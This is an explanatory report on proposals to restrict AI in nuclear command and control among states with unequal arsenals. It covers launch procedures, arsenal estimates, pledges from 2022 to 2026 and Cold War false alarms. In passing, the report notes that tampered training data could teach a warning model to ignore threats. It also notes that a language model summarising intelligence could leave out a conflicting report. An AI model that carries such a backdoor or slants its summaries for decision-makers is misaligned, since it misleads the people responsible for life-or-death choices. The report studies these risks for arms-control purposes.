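# Restricting AI in nuclear command and control between states with unequal arsenals

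## How nuclear command systems work and how arsenals differ

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to detect a nuclear attack, decide how to respond and send a launch order to its forces. Nine states have such a system: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. All nine keep much of their system secret, and most of what outsiders know is about the American one.

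Kristensen and Korda (2026) report in *World nuclear forces*, their annual survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that machine learning, a form of artificial intelligence (AI), is now used in developing and operating many of these systems. Analysts assume that it mostly supports tasks such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance or running training simulators, and that it has no role in targeting, crisis advice or launch authority. Secrecy makes this assumption hard to confirm.

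A restriction on AI in NC3 would require the same commitment from states with very unequal arsenals. Russia has about 4,400 usable warheads and North Korea perhaps 60. States also differ in how confident they can be that enough of their weapons would survive an attack to strike back, and a large arsenal does not guarantee that confidence. Both differences affect what a government needs from NC3 in the half hour or less between a warning and the first explosion.

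### From warning to launch

The American system is meant to satisfy what Hays (2026) calls the "always/never rule" in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists. Positive control is the assurance that forces will always carry out a valid order, and negative control is the assurance that nobody can use a weapon without one. The two conflict because extra locks and checks strengthen negative control but add delay.

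If Russia fired intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) at the United States, the total warning time might be no more than 15 to 30 minutes, according to Hays. Infrared satellites would be the first to detect the launch, from the heat of the rocket motors. The clearest indication of how fast such satellites can work is a Pentagon estimate, cited by Kristensen and Korda, that China's newer system can detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes.

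In the next step, assessment, officers compare the satellite data with data from ground radars, which detect the missiles once they rise above the horizon. American practice requires two independent kinds of sensor to agree before anyone treats an attack as real, a rule called dual phenomenology. A satellite can register another heat source as a launch, and a radar can malfunction, but the two are unlikely to produce the same error at the same time. Software that merges the sensor data also has to distinguish real missiles from decoys, atmospheric effects and false signals that an intruder has planted.

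Meanwhile, officers open a series of conferences over secure lines. They use the early ones only to assess the warning. If the warning still seems credible, a missile attack conference connects the President, the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of US nuclear forces. Each conference follows a script, so nobody has to decide under pressure who speaks next or which check comes first.

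Only the President can order the use of US nuclear weapons. A military aide who is always nearby carries a briefcase, the "football", with the war plans and communications equipment. The President proves his identity with codes from a card, the "biscuit", and picks an option. Some options are standing plans, and planners at Strategic Command can adapt others to the crisis.

The Pentagon's command centre, working with Strategic Command, turns that choice into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code, and sends it by several routes at once. Satellites and radio carry it to bombers and missile silos. Aircraft trailing very long antennas send it at very low frequencies, which penetrate seawater, so submarines can receive it without surfacing and giving away their position.

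Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold. Two people must confirm and act, and no single person knows enough to complete the procedure. Most American weapons also have an electronic lock, called a permissive action link, that opens only with the right code. Bombers can still turn back after this point, but nobody can recall or disable a missile in flight.

If the alert takes three to four minutes, as in the estimate of China's system, a flight of 15 to 30 minutes leaves 11 to 27 minutes for the remaining steps, from radar confirmation to the missiles leaving their silos. The President has only part of that time to decide. Ronald Reagan recalled in his memoir *An American Life* (1990) that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen. Against missiles from a nearby submarine, or between neighbours such as India and Pakistan, the whole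 sequence has to fit into a few minutes, which may not be enough.

### First strike, second strike and crisis stability

A first strike, in the strict sense, is an opening nuclear attack meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate. A second strike is the victim's retaliation with whatever weapons survive. Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to carry out a second strike, called second-strike capability, because a government that expects devastating retaliation has little reason to attack. An arsenal is secure if its owner is confident of keeping that capability after any first strike, and insecure if not.

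An attacker could try to remove a state's ability to retaliate through counterforce, which means attacking its nuclear forces and their command system rather than its cities. Decapitation is a narrower form of counterforce that kills the leaders or cuts the links they need to order retaliation. If it succeeds, the state's missiles may be intact but unusable.

A state that fears either can launch on warning, while the incoming weapons are still in flight; launch under attack, after the first of them have exploded; or ride out the attack and answer later with the forces that survive. Launching on warning saves missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos, but it means acting on sensor data alone, so a false alarm could start the war that the arsenal exists to prevent. Riding out the attack removes that danger, but only a state with a secure arsenal can rely on it. Hays writes that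 the United States deliberately leaves unclear which of the three it would choose.

Crisis stability exists when neither side in a confrontation believes it would do better by striking first than by waiting. A government that does not want war may still attack if it expects to be attacked, and its opponent may expect an attack too. Thomas Schelling, an American economist and one of the founders of deterrence theory, called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

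Missile design can add to the fear of a first strike. Suppose two rivals keep their missiles in silos, each missile carries m warheads, and an attacker needs k warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. One attacking missile can then destroy m/k silos, each holding m warheads, so the attacker destroys m/k warheads for each one it uses. With one warhead per missile and two needed per silo, the ratio is one half, and the attacker uses up its own arsenal faster than it destroys its rival's. With ten warheads per missile, the ratio is five, and striking first brings a large advantage, even if each side's total number of warheads is the same as before. Kristensen and Korda describe the result as pressure on leaders to launch pre-emptively in a crisis, before they lose their most capable weapons.

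### Size and security

Three kinds of force show how far apart the size of an arsenal and its security can lie.

The United States keeps 400 ICBMs, each now with a single warhead, in fixed silos whose locations an opponent knows. Russia has roughly 1,600 warheads deployed on strategic missiles, so it could in principle aim two at every American silo and have half of them left over. The American missiles would survive only if launched before the attack arrived, which is why both countries keep silo missiles ready to fire at short notice. The safety of a large silo force therefore depends on fast warning, but acting that fast leaves less time to catch an error. The American arsenal is secure because of its submarines, which carry about 970 deployed warheads by Kristensen and Korda's count.

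Britain has 225 warheads, about a sixteenth of the American stockpile, and no silos at all. It has four missile submarines and keeps at least one on patrol at all times, with about 40 warheads aboard. As long as no opponent can find that boat, a British prime minister has no need to launch on warning and could wait for hours or days to learn what had happened. Decapitation has an answer too, and it is a piece of paper: each submarine carries a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister tells the captain what to do if all communications are lost. (The Soviet Union's answer to the same fear was Perimeter, a partly automated launch system.)

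The British arrangement is secure but relies on a single submarine at sea. If an opponent found and sank it, Britain could lose its entire second-strike capability. Maintenance delays have lengthened patrols from about 60–70 days in the 1970s to 150–200 days in recent years, and Kristensen and Korda link the long patrols to operating errors, accidents and crew problems.

Land-based mobile missiles spread that risk. They ride on trucks and hide in tunnels, and an attacker has to find every one. If each of n launchers has an independent chance p of surviving an attack, the chance that none survives is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 50 launchers with only a 10 per cent chance each, that is about half of one per cent, and on average five would survive. These figures are invented, but they show why a modest force of poorly protected launchers can still deter. The result depends on the launchers' chances being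 independent, and it would no longer hold if an attacker learned to track trucks in general, which would lower every launcher's chances at once.

China has long relied on such a force. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) judge that even a large nuclear adversary could not stop China from retaliating with at least some missiles, because the launchers sit in tunnels across vast mountainous areas. They add that this holds even if China keeps no missiles on alert in peacetime. North Korea also uses mobile missiles, but it has about one-eightieth of China's area, so the same conclusion may not apply.

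Submarines do not guarantee security either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese Nuclear Weapons, 2025* estimated that Chinese submarines were patrolling continuously with nuclear weapons aboard but could not hit the continental United States from their operating areas. The 2026 account is less definite about the warheads, noting that some US officials say they are aboard but that nobody has confirmed it.

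### The nine arsenals

The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. Their reliability ranges from the American figure, which builds on numbers Washington has published, to the Israeli one, which is close to informed guesswork. "Stockpile" means warheads available to the military. The United States, Russia and France also hold about 1,340, 1,020 and 80 retired warheads, respectively, that await dismantling.

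| State | Stockpile | Main survivable force | Alert practice | Who may order use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | Submarines and mobile ICBMs | Many strategic missiles on high alert; short-range warheads in storage | President |
| United States | 3,700 | Submarines | Silo missiles and submarines on high alert | President |
| China | 620 | Mobile missiles in tunnels; six submarines | Nearly all warheads apart from launchers; perhaps 34 deployed | Central Military Commission |
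| France | 290 | Submarines | Some submarine warheads on high alert | President |
| United Kingdom | 225 | Submarines, one always at sea | Some submarine warheads on high alert | Prime minister |
| India | 190 | Land missiles; three submarines | Nearly all in storage; perhaps 12 on one submarine at times | Nuclear Command Authority, under the prime minister |
| Pakistan | 170 | Mobile land missiles | All in storage | National Command Authority, a civilian and military body |
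| Israel | 90 | Land missiles, possibly submarines | In storage, as far as outsiders can tell | Undisclosed |
| North Korea | 60 | Mobile land missiles | No warheads known to be deployed | Kim Jong Un |

The United States and Russia hold about 83 per cent of the world's usable warheads and nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 that are on high alert. In most of the smaller arsenals, warheads would first have to be moved from storage to a launcher. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025; since updated to 2026) places Pakistan's entire stockpile in central storage, mostly in the south of the country. Storage is a strong form of negative control, because a warhead that is not on a missile cannot be launched in response to a false alarm. But it also means an attacker has few sites to hit. In May 2025 India used conventional weapons to strike Pakistani air and missile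 bases, some of which analysts believe have nuclear missions.

China builds delay into its launch procedure. Kristensen and colleagues describe six stages of alert, from day-to-day readiness to a formal launch order. Designated base commanders gain authority to launch at the fourth stage, but only after the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body, has sent the formal order. They think recent purges among the missile force's commanders make it even less likely that the leadership hands warheads to the military in normal times.

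China's arsenal is growing faster than any other, so it is uncertain how long this will last. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China had about 600 warheads in January 2025 and 620 a year later. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. To reach 1,000 by the start of 2030, China would have to add about 95 a year, nearly five times the 20 it added in 2025. The Pentagon earlier projected 1,500 by 2035, but its reports since 2023 have omitted that figure, and even 1,500 would be less than half of the American stockpile.

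All of these numbers warrant caution. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but the Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the present figure of over 600 from the missiles they can observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new silos that China may not have filled.

Those silos matter more to the command system than the total does. China has built about 350 of them in recent years, along with early-warning satellites and radars, and the Pentagon concludes that China intends to adopt launch on warning, for which the Chinese term translates as "early warning counterstrike". Kristensen and colleagues think the evidence does not prove a formal change of posture, and China maintains that it will never use nuclear weapons first. Still, mobile missiles in tunnels can be launched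 after an attack has hit, while missiles in silos get much of their value from being launched before incoming warheads arrive. China could end up with a larger arsenal and depend more on fast, correct warning.

### What arms control is for

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin wrote that arms control should make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and cheaper to prepare for. They counted as arms control any military cooperation between potential enemies that serves these aims. Treaties, hotlines and tacit understandings all qualify, and a promise to keep AI out of part of NC3 would too.

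One measure can serve some of these aims and damage another. If two rivals agreed to halve their warheads, a war between them would probably kill fewer people, and both would save money. But if each made the cut by scrapping its single-warhead missiles and keeping a few that carry ten, the ratio worked out above would rise from one half to five, and a first strike would look more attractive than before the treaty. Building submarines is expensive and may add warheads, but it can give both sides less reason to hurry.

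New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, so no numerical limit now applies to the arsenal of any of the nine nuclear-armed states. Restricting AI in NC3 would not cap arsenals or remove any warheads, and it would save little money, so nearly all of its value would have to come from making war less likely. That value could differ greatly between a state that can wait out an attack and one that thinks it cannot.

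## What a restriction could forbid and what states have agreed

Computers have helped run nuclear command systems since the 1950s, when the US Air Force began using them to track bombers by radar. No nuclear-armed state could comply with a ban on all automation in these systems, so governments that want to restrict AI have to specify which kinds of software to bar from which tasks. The most widely shared commitment among nuclear-armed states covers a single task, the decision to use nuclear weapons.

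### Fixed rules and trained models

*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) defines AI in NC3 as software trained on large datasets, as opposed to software that follows pre-programmed rules. Two hypothetical devices show why the difference matters.

The first device passes launch authority to officers in a bunker if three conditions are met: sensors have registered a nuclear explosion on home territory, links to the high command have been down for a set time, and the leadership switched the device on beforehand. Three yes-or-no conditions give 2³ = 8 combinations, so an engineer can test them all and confirm that only one triggers the device. Anyone who has the design knows what the device will do with a given set of inputs, though it could still cause a disaster if, for example, a sensor registered an earthquake as an explosion.

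The second device looks at infrared images from a satellite and estimates the probability that they show a missile launch. It relies on a very large number of internal weights, which training adjusted until the outputs matched the labels on past images, rather than on a rule that someone wrote. Even a small image, 100 pixels by 100 with 256 levels of brightness, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits, so testers can try only a sample. Their sample cannot include a real nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one. Mennesson and Harjani cite this shortage of data as a reason a system that does well in simulations may struggle in actual operations. They add that an adversary who tampered with the training data could teach a system to ignore particular threats, and that the tampering might stay hidden until a crisis.

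Only the second device is AI under this definition, although the first comes much closer to starting a war by itself. The Soviet Perimeter system, designed decades before modern machine learning, resembles the first. A treaty that banned "AI" from launch procedures without further defining the term would permit Perimeter.

Many real systems would combine trained models with fixed rules. Suppose a trained model estimates the probability of an attack and a fixed rule sounds the alarm whenever that probability passes 0.9. If the government said that a simple rule sounds the alarm and an inspector said that the alarm depends on AI, both would be right. A restriction therefore has to name the task as well as the technology.

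### From the narrowest restriction to the widest

American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction, which means carrying out the decision. A restriction could cover part of one function or all five. What a state would have to give up depends on the AI it uses now, and there is little public evidence about that. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Kristensen and Korda later reported machine learning in many of these systems, but this need not contradict him, because the assumed uses are mostly maintenance and training, which are far removed from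 the functions he had in mind.

**No AI decision to launch.** No public evidence suggests that the United States, Russia or China has delegated the launch order to a machine, so as far as outsiders know, states would give up only a future option. Shanahan calls automating launch authority one of the gravest risks and also one of the easier ones to prohibit. The restriction would not affect autonomy in the weapon itself. For example, Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone whose tests the American delegate criticised at the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), would steer itself across an ocean, but only after a person had sent it.

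A **ban on automated retaliation** would cover any mechanism, trained or rule-based, that launches weapons or hands over launch authority when preset conditions are met. The only known candidate is Russia's Perimeter system. Former Soviet officers have said it would pass authority to a crew in a protected bunker, who would then fire rockets that broadcast the launch order to the rest of the force. The commander of Russia's missile force said in 2011 that it was still in service. Whether Russia would have to dismantle it depends on whether the crew counts as human control, since they would act with little information of their own and with the leadership dead or silent. The United States and China have no known equivalent.

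**No AI recommendation of nuclear options.** A state would have to remove trained software that generates, ranks or tailors strike plans for its leader's advisers. It is unclear whether the United States uses such software. General Anthony Cotton, then head of U.S. Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate decision-making", but that AI would stay subordinate to human authority. He was describing the command's direction, and his testimony does not show that any model proposes nuclear options today. The evidence for China is even less specific. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, said the Chinese military had sought AI to speed up its decisions and act faster than its opponents, but he did not single out nuclear forces. ("SI",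 for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) There is no comparable public information about Russia.

It is hard to define which software this restriction would cover. A program that calculates flight times and blast damage from equations is ordinary software, and planners have used such programs for decades. A trained model that sorts the results from best to worst is a recommender, even if its makers call it a display tool. General-purpose chatbots make the problem harder. Shanahan worries that staff outside the nuclear system will use them to draft assessments that end up in nuclear planning, with no label showing where the text came from.

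**A ban on AI assessment of attack warnings** would require a state to remove any trained models from the software that interprets satellite and radar data. Officers would rely on conventional signal processing and their own judgement. It is not publicly known whether the American or Russian software that merges these data already contains trained models. China's warning satellites and radars are largely new, so it could exclude AI from the start. If it instead builds the system around AI, removing it later could be expensive.

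A ban that applied only inside the warning centre would miss much of the intelligence that shapes what officers believe about an attack before any sensor registers one. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that applies image recognition to surveillance footage, belongs to conventional intelligence. If similar software indicated that an opponent's mobile missiles were leaving their bases, officers would interpret the next radar signal in that light. The restriction would also give up a possible benefit. Shanahan lists better early warning among the ways AI could make nuclear rivals safer, though he thinks the dangers outweigh the benefits if AI greatly speeds up decisions or pushes people out of them.

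**The widest restriction would ban AI from planning, communications and cyber defence.** It would remove software that predicts equipment failures, routes messages around damaged links or detects network intruders. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, by Shanahan's count, and many others feed into them. Commercial security products now commonly include trained models, so operators would have to replace ordinary tools as well as specialised ones. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* lists American uses of AI in protecting nuclear facilities from cyberattack, managing the security of the arsenal, modelling conflicts and organising logistics. The list is plausible but unsourced and unconfirmed, and the article has no similar list for Russia or China.

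Giving up AI in cyber defence could leave a state more exposed to intrusion. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese specialists warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could give either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. A government that expects such intrusions will want good automated defences and will resist any agreement broad enough to prohibit them.

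### The record since 2022

The United States, the United Kingdom and France made the first joint commitment in a working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). They promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They called this long-standing policy and did not mention AI. In October 2022, the Biden administration repeated the idea in its Nuclear Posture Review, which also covered decisions to stop using nuclear weapons.

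In 2023 the State Department put the same sentence into the draft of a political declaration on military AI, which it hoped many governments would endorse, and then took it out. As Shanahan points out, the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. The sentence appeared again in September 2024, in a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" at a summit on military AI in Seoul. About 60 governments endorsed the blueprint, including the three Western nuclear powers. China attended but declined to endorse it, and Russia did not take part.

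Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China thus accepted a statement about the decision after refusing the Seoul document, which also covered "informing and executing" it. China may have objected to those extra words, but the Seoul document dealt with much else, and the objection may have been to another paragraph or to the forum.

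Congress has put a version of the principle into law. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, signed in December 2024, declares it American policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The safeguards it lists include the authentication of messages from commanders and the requirement of positive human action to carry out a presidential decision. The act goes further than the Lima statement because it covers what happens after the decision. But it is a statement of policy and does not ban any particular kind of software or create a penalty. A stricter bill, introduced in 2023, would have denied federal money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without "meaningful human control". Congress did not enact it as a separate law.

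Mexico took the matter to the United Nations in 2025, and the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which is not binding. The Assembly demands that humans keep control and oversight of all nuclear command systems, including rule-based ones without AI, such as Perimeter. It also urges the nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". This second provision doesn't cover systems without AI.

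The committee vote was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). Six of the eight opponents were nuclear-armed states, and the other two were Argentina and Burundi. On 1 December 2025 the full UN General Assembly adopted the text by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it.

| State | Vote in December 2025 | Stated reason |
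|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, France | Against | The text does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI |
| Russia | Against | Premature at the Assembly before the nuclear-armed states have discussed it among themselves |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None given by Mennesson and Harjani |
| China | Abstained | Similar to those of the other recognised nuclear powers |
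| India | Abstained | None given by Mennesson and Harjani |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text omits nuclear risks of AI outside NC3 and overlooks how states differ in managing and disclosing their systems |

The Western reason comes from France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a statement for all three governments, and the Russian, Chinese and Pakistani reasons come from Mennesson and Harjani's summary. The three Western governments repeated their 2022 promise on human control in the same short passage in which they rejected the resolution. Their complaint about balance is partly fair. The resolution mentions opportunities only for verifying and supporting disarmament, and it has nothing on better warning or more reliable communications. Some governments without nuclear weapons noticed this too. Japan abstained, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour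 but thought the text could have better shown how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, and that it conflated AI's particular weaknesses with the general hazards of digital systems. Egypt, by contrast, complained that the sponsors had given up much of their ambition in order to win over nuclear-armed states, which had rejected the text anyway.

The United States probably had objections beyond balance. On the same day, the Assembly passed a broader resolution on military AI by 167 to 5, and the United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea among the five opponents. Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan neither opposed it nor abstained. The American delegation had supported a similar text in 2024. It now objected that the resolution might lead to a global regime of "centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions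 on Military Use of AI*). A nuclear text with a paragraph on the benefits of AI might therefore satisfy Britain and France but not the United States.

### Talks in 2026

The 2026 NPT review conference could have given the principle a wider basis, because the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France are all in the treaty as recognised nuclear powers. It ended without an agreed outcome document, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), so it produced no common language on AI. Russia had said in 2025 that the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first, and they may be doing so. Pravda.Ru reports, second-hand from the Arms Control Association, that the five are holding closed consultations on strategic stability and AI. No joint commitment from such talks is public.

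The September 2026 summit between Washington and Beijing ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), although American officials had earlier announced plans for a line on which each side could warn the other of AI incidents. The two governments also announced a dialogue, which the American readout called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese readout called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November 2026 (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

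Whether the US-China dialogue on AI has taken place depends on whether a discussion between the two presidents counts. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States had begun the work "by establishing a new dialogue with China", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But in the same speech he described the coming meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen as an occasion to advance that dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still treated the talks as pending and noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the warning line. The presidents then met and discussed AI. No public report up to late November describes a formal session of officials,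 so the dialogue may not have gone beyond the announcement and the presidents' discussion.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions", as quoted in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. VOA found that no written statement included the agreement. The declaration the two men issued there with Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). As Bessent described it, the agreement between Trump and Xi covers far more than the Lima statement because it applies to all military decisions, but it also requires less, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

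### Why a pledge about the decision leaves most uses alone

The main texts differ in what they place under human control. In 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the three Western nuclear powers extended it to all actions critical to "informing and executing" that decision, which on a natural reading includes warning, advice and the transmission of orders. In resolution 80/23 the General Assembly applied it to command systems as a whole. A government can consistently accept the first position and reject the other two.

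Even the broader wordings describe a role for people and do not exclude any software. Suppose a trained model interprets the satellite images and an officer looks at its conclusion before passing it on. Britain and France could both call that human control of an action critical to informing a decision, even if the officer had only thirty seconds and no way to inspect the images independently. Specialists distinguish a human "in the loop", whose approval the system needs before it acts, from a human "on the loop", who can only interrupt it. Neither term specifies how much time or independent information the person must have. Mennesson and Harjani list the definition of human control and the meaning of oversight among the open questions. Switzerland voted for the resolution but similarly objected that the text does not address what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons.

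The wording is vague partly because that lets governments agree. A precise standard would also burden some states more than others because their procedures differ, and Pakistan raised a similar point in 2025. Requiring a minimum number of human steps would change little for a state that keeps its warheads in storage, since a launch there already takes many people. If a state has silo missiles on alert, each added step would use up some of the few minutes its leader has to decide.

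The Lima statement covers only the final step of decision-making, one of the five functions in American doctrine. It does not restrict AI in force management, planning, situation monitoring or force direction. A government could leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to a human being, as Biden and Xi affirmed, and still rely on AI in the steps leading up to it. In a crisis, a trained model could classify a rocket's heat signature as an attack, and another could merge that result with the radar data and report high confidence. A language model could condense several intelligence reports into a page for the leader's advisers and leave out the conflicting one. Planning software could then offer three of the dozens of options that planners have prepared. The leader would read the page, pick one of the three and give the order in person.

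Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, argued that the most consequential risks may come from AI that shapes what commanders believe and speeds up their decisions, and may have little to do with direct authority over the weapons. He still regards the Lima statement as an important starting point and, speaking two weeks before the September summit, hoped that Trump and Xi would begin to turn it into concrete measures. In 2025 he had proposed a modest step that a government could take alone, which was to require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support the development of nuclear options. This would not remove any software, but the leader in the example would at least know that AI had written the page.

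## The case that every nuclear state gains from restraint

The usual argument for restricting AI in nuclear command and control starts from the risk of accidents. A mistaken launch would devastate the target whatever the size of either arsenal, so each nuclear-armed state benefits when its opponents' command systems are reliable. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, calls for the major nuclear-armed states to make a formal, ideally binding, commitment to human control over nuclear use. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, also want agreements among nuclear powers, though they expect more good from AI than Kimball does. Many officials also worry about accidents. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* reports that the drafters of the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review put its sentence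 on human control in a paragraph about unintended escalation.

### Why the size of the arsenals drops out

If a false alarm convinces a government that war has begun, the threat of retaliation cannot restrain it. The United States, with 3,700 warheads, therefore cannot deter a mistaken North Korean launch any better than a state with 60 could.

Suppose two rivals each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistaken launch in any year (an invented rate, because nobody knows the real one). Over 50 years, the chance of at least one mistaken launch is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 per cent. If one rival makes its own system ten times more reliable, the risk falls to 5.4 per cent. If both do, it falls to 1 per cent. In this calculation, which does not depend on the size of either arsenal, each state can remove only the risk from its own system and depends on its rival to remove the rest.

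A full Russian salvo would do far more harm than a few North Korean missiles, so two states with unequal arsenals would not gain equally from greater reliability. But both would gain, provided that the restriction reduces mistakes and deprives neither of its second-strike capability.

Governments have acted on this interest before. In 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a protocol on messages about nuclear incidents, which may have stayed entirely secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). After the Cold War, Russia's warning network began to break down, and Forden, Podvig and Postol argued in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that this raised the risk of accidental nuclear war. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) examined the cost of giving Russia better early-warning data to make a mistaken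 Russian launch less likely. However, both examples involve the two largest arsenals, and neither required a government to give up a capability.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American-Canadian warning centre in Colorado, showed a mass Soviet missile attack because a test scenario had entered the live display. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) gave President Jimmy Carter the official account, most of which came from Harold Brown, his Secretary of Defense. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was false. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but neither the radars, which were working normally, nor the satellites had detected any. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, received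 data directly from the sensors and noticed the mismatch within 60 seconds. A conference of officers dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes.

Ten fighters and the President's airborne command post took off during the alarm, the command post without the President aboard. The press blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this account a distortion. It reports that software under test had somehow fed the regular display, and that NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

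Accounts differ on how far the alarm spread. Brown told Carter that no American nuclear forces had raised their alert level, but the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown wrote within days of the event, though he had reason to reassure the President. In the best-known version, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told by telephone at three in the morning that 2,200 missiles were coming and was a minute away from calling Carter. That version comes second-hand from the memoir of Robert Gates, who had worked for Brzezinski.

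The 1980 alarms came from a small, faulty computer at NORAD that converted warning data into messages for the other command centres. When there was nothing to report, each message should have carried a string of zeros, but on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June the computer inserted 2s at random. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's memorandum to Carter, gives the times. The May alarm lasted six seconds. On 3 June SAC's screen showed 2 missiles and then 200, and within two minutes SAC had ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The Pentagon's screen showed nothing until the twelfth minute, when 200 missiles appeared, followed shortly by 220 that had supposedly already landed.

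NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed any of this. According to Brown, the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning because the boards displaying the missile counts carried no satellite or radar readings. SAC still took 33 minutes to end its alert.

Technicians then added a software check to catch the error if it recurred. It did three days later, but the check failed to identify it at once, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended after 17 minutes. In 1979 Brown had assured Carter that the system allowed human judgement to override computer mistakes. He now wrote that his confidence in the computers had weakened further, and he wanted to ensure that repeated false alarms did not lead anyone to ignore a real one.

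*Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) recounts how Soviet warning satellites reported five American missiles on 26 September 1983. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds looked like rocket exhaust. The satellites' designers had taken pride in leaving the assessment to computers, and the software classified the signals as launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had only minutes to advise his superiors. He reported a malfunction because he thought five missiles were too few for a real attack and the radars had detected nothing.

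Petrov was right, but he may not have prevented a war on his own. At least three levels of command stood between his bunker and a decision, and Soviet plans at the time called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. But Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, believed that the top leaders would have retaliated if their officers had told them an attack was under way.

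On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the Northern Lights. Norway had given notice weeks earlier, but it never reached the Russian radar crew, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). The radar worked properly, but the rocket it detected resembled an American Trident missile launched from a submarine. Wright (2015), in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*, explains that the rocket's path suggested a high-altitude nuclear explosion, which an attacker might use to blind Russian radars before a larger strike. During the flight of about 20 minutes, President Boris Yeltsin and his two top defence officials activated their nuclear briefcases.

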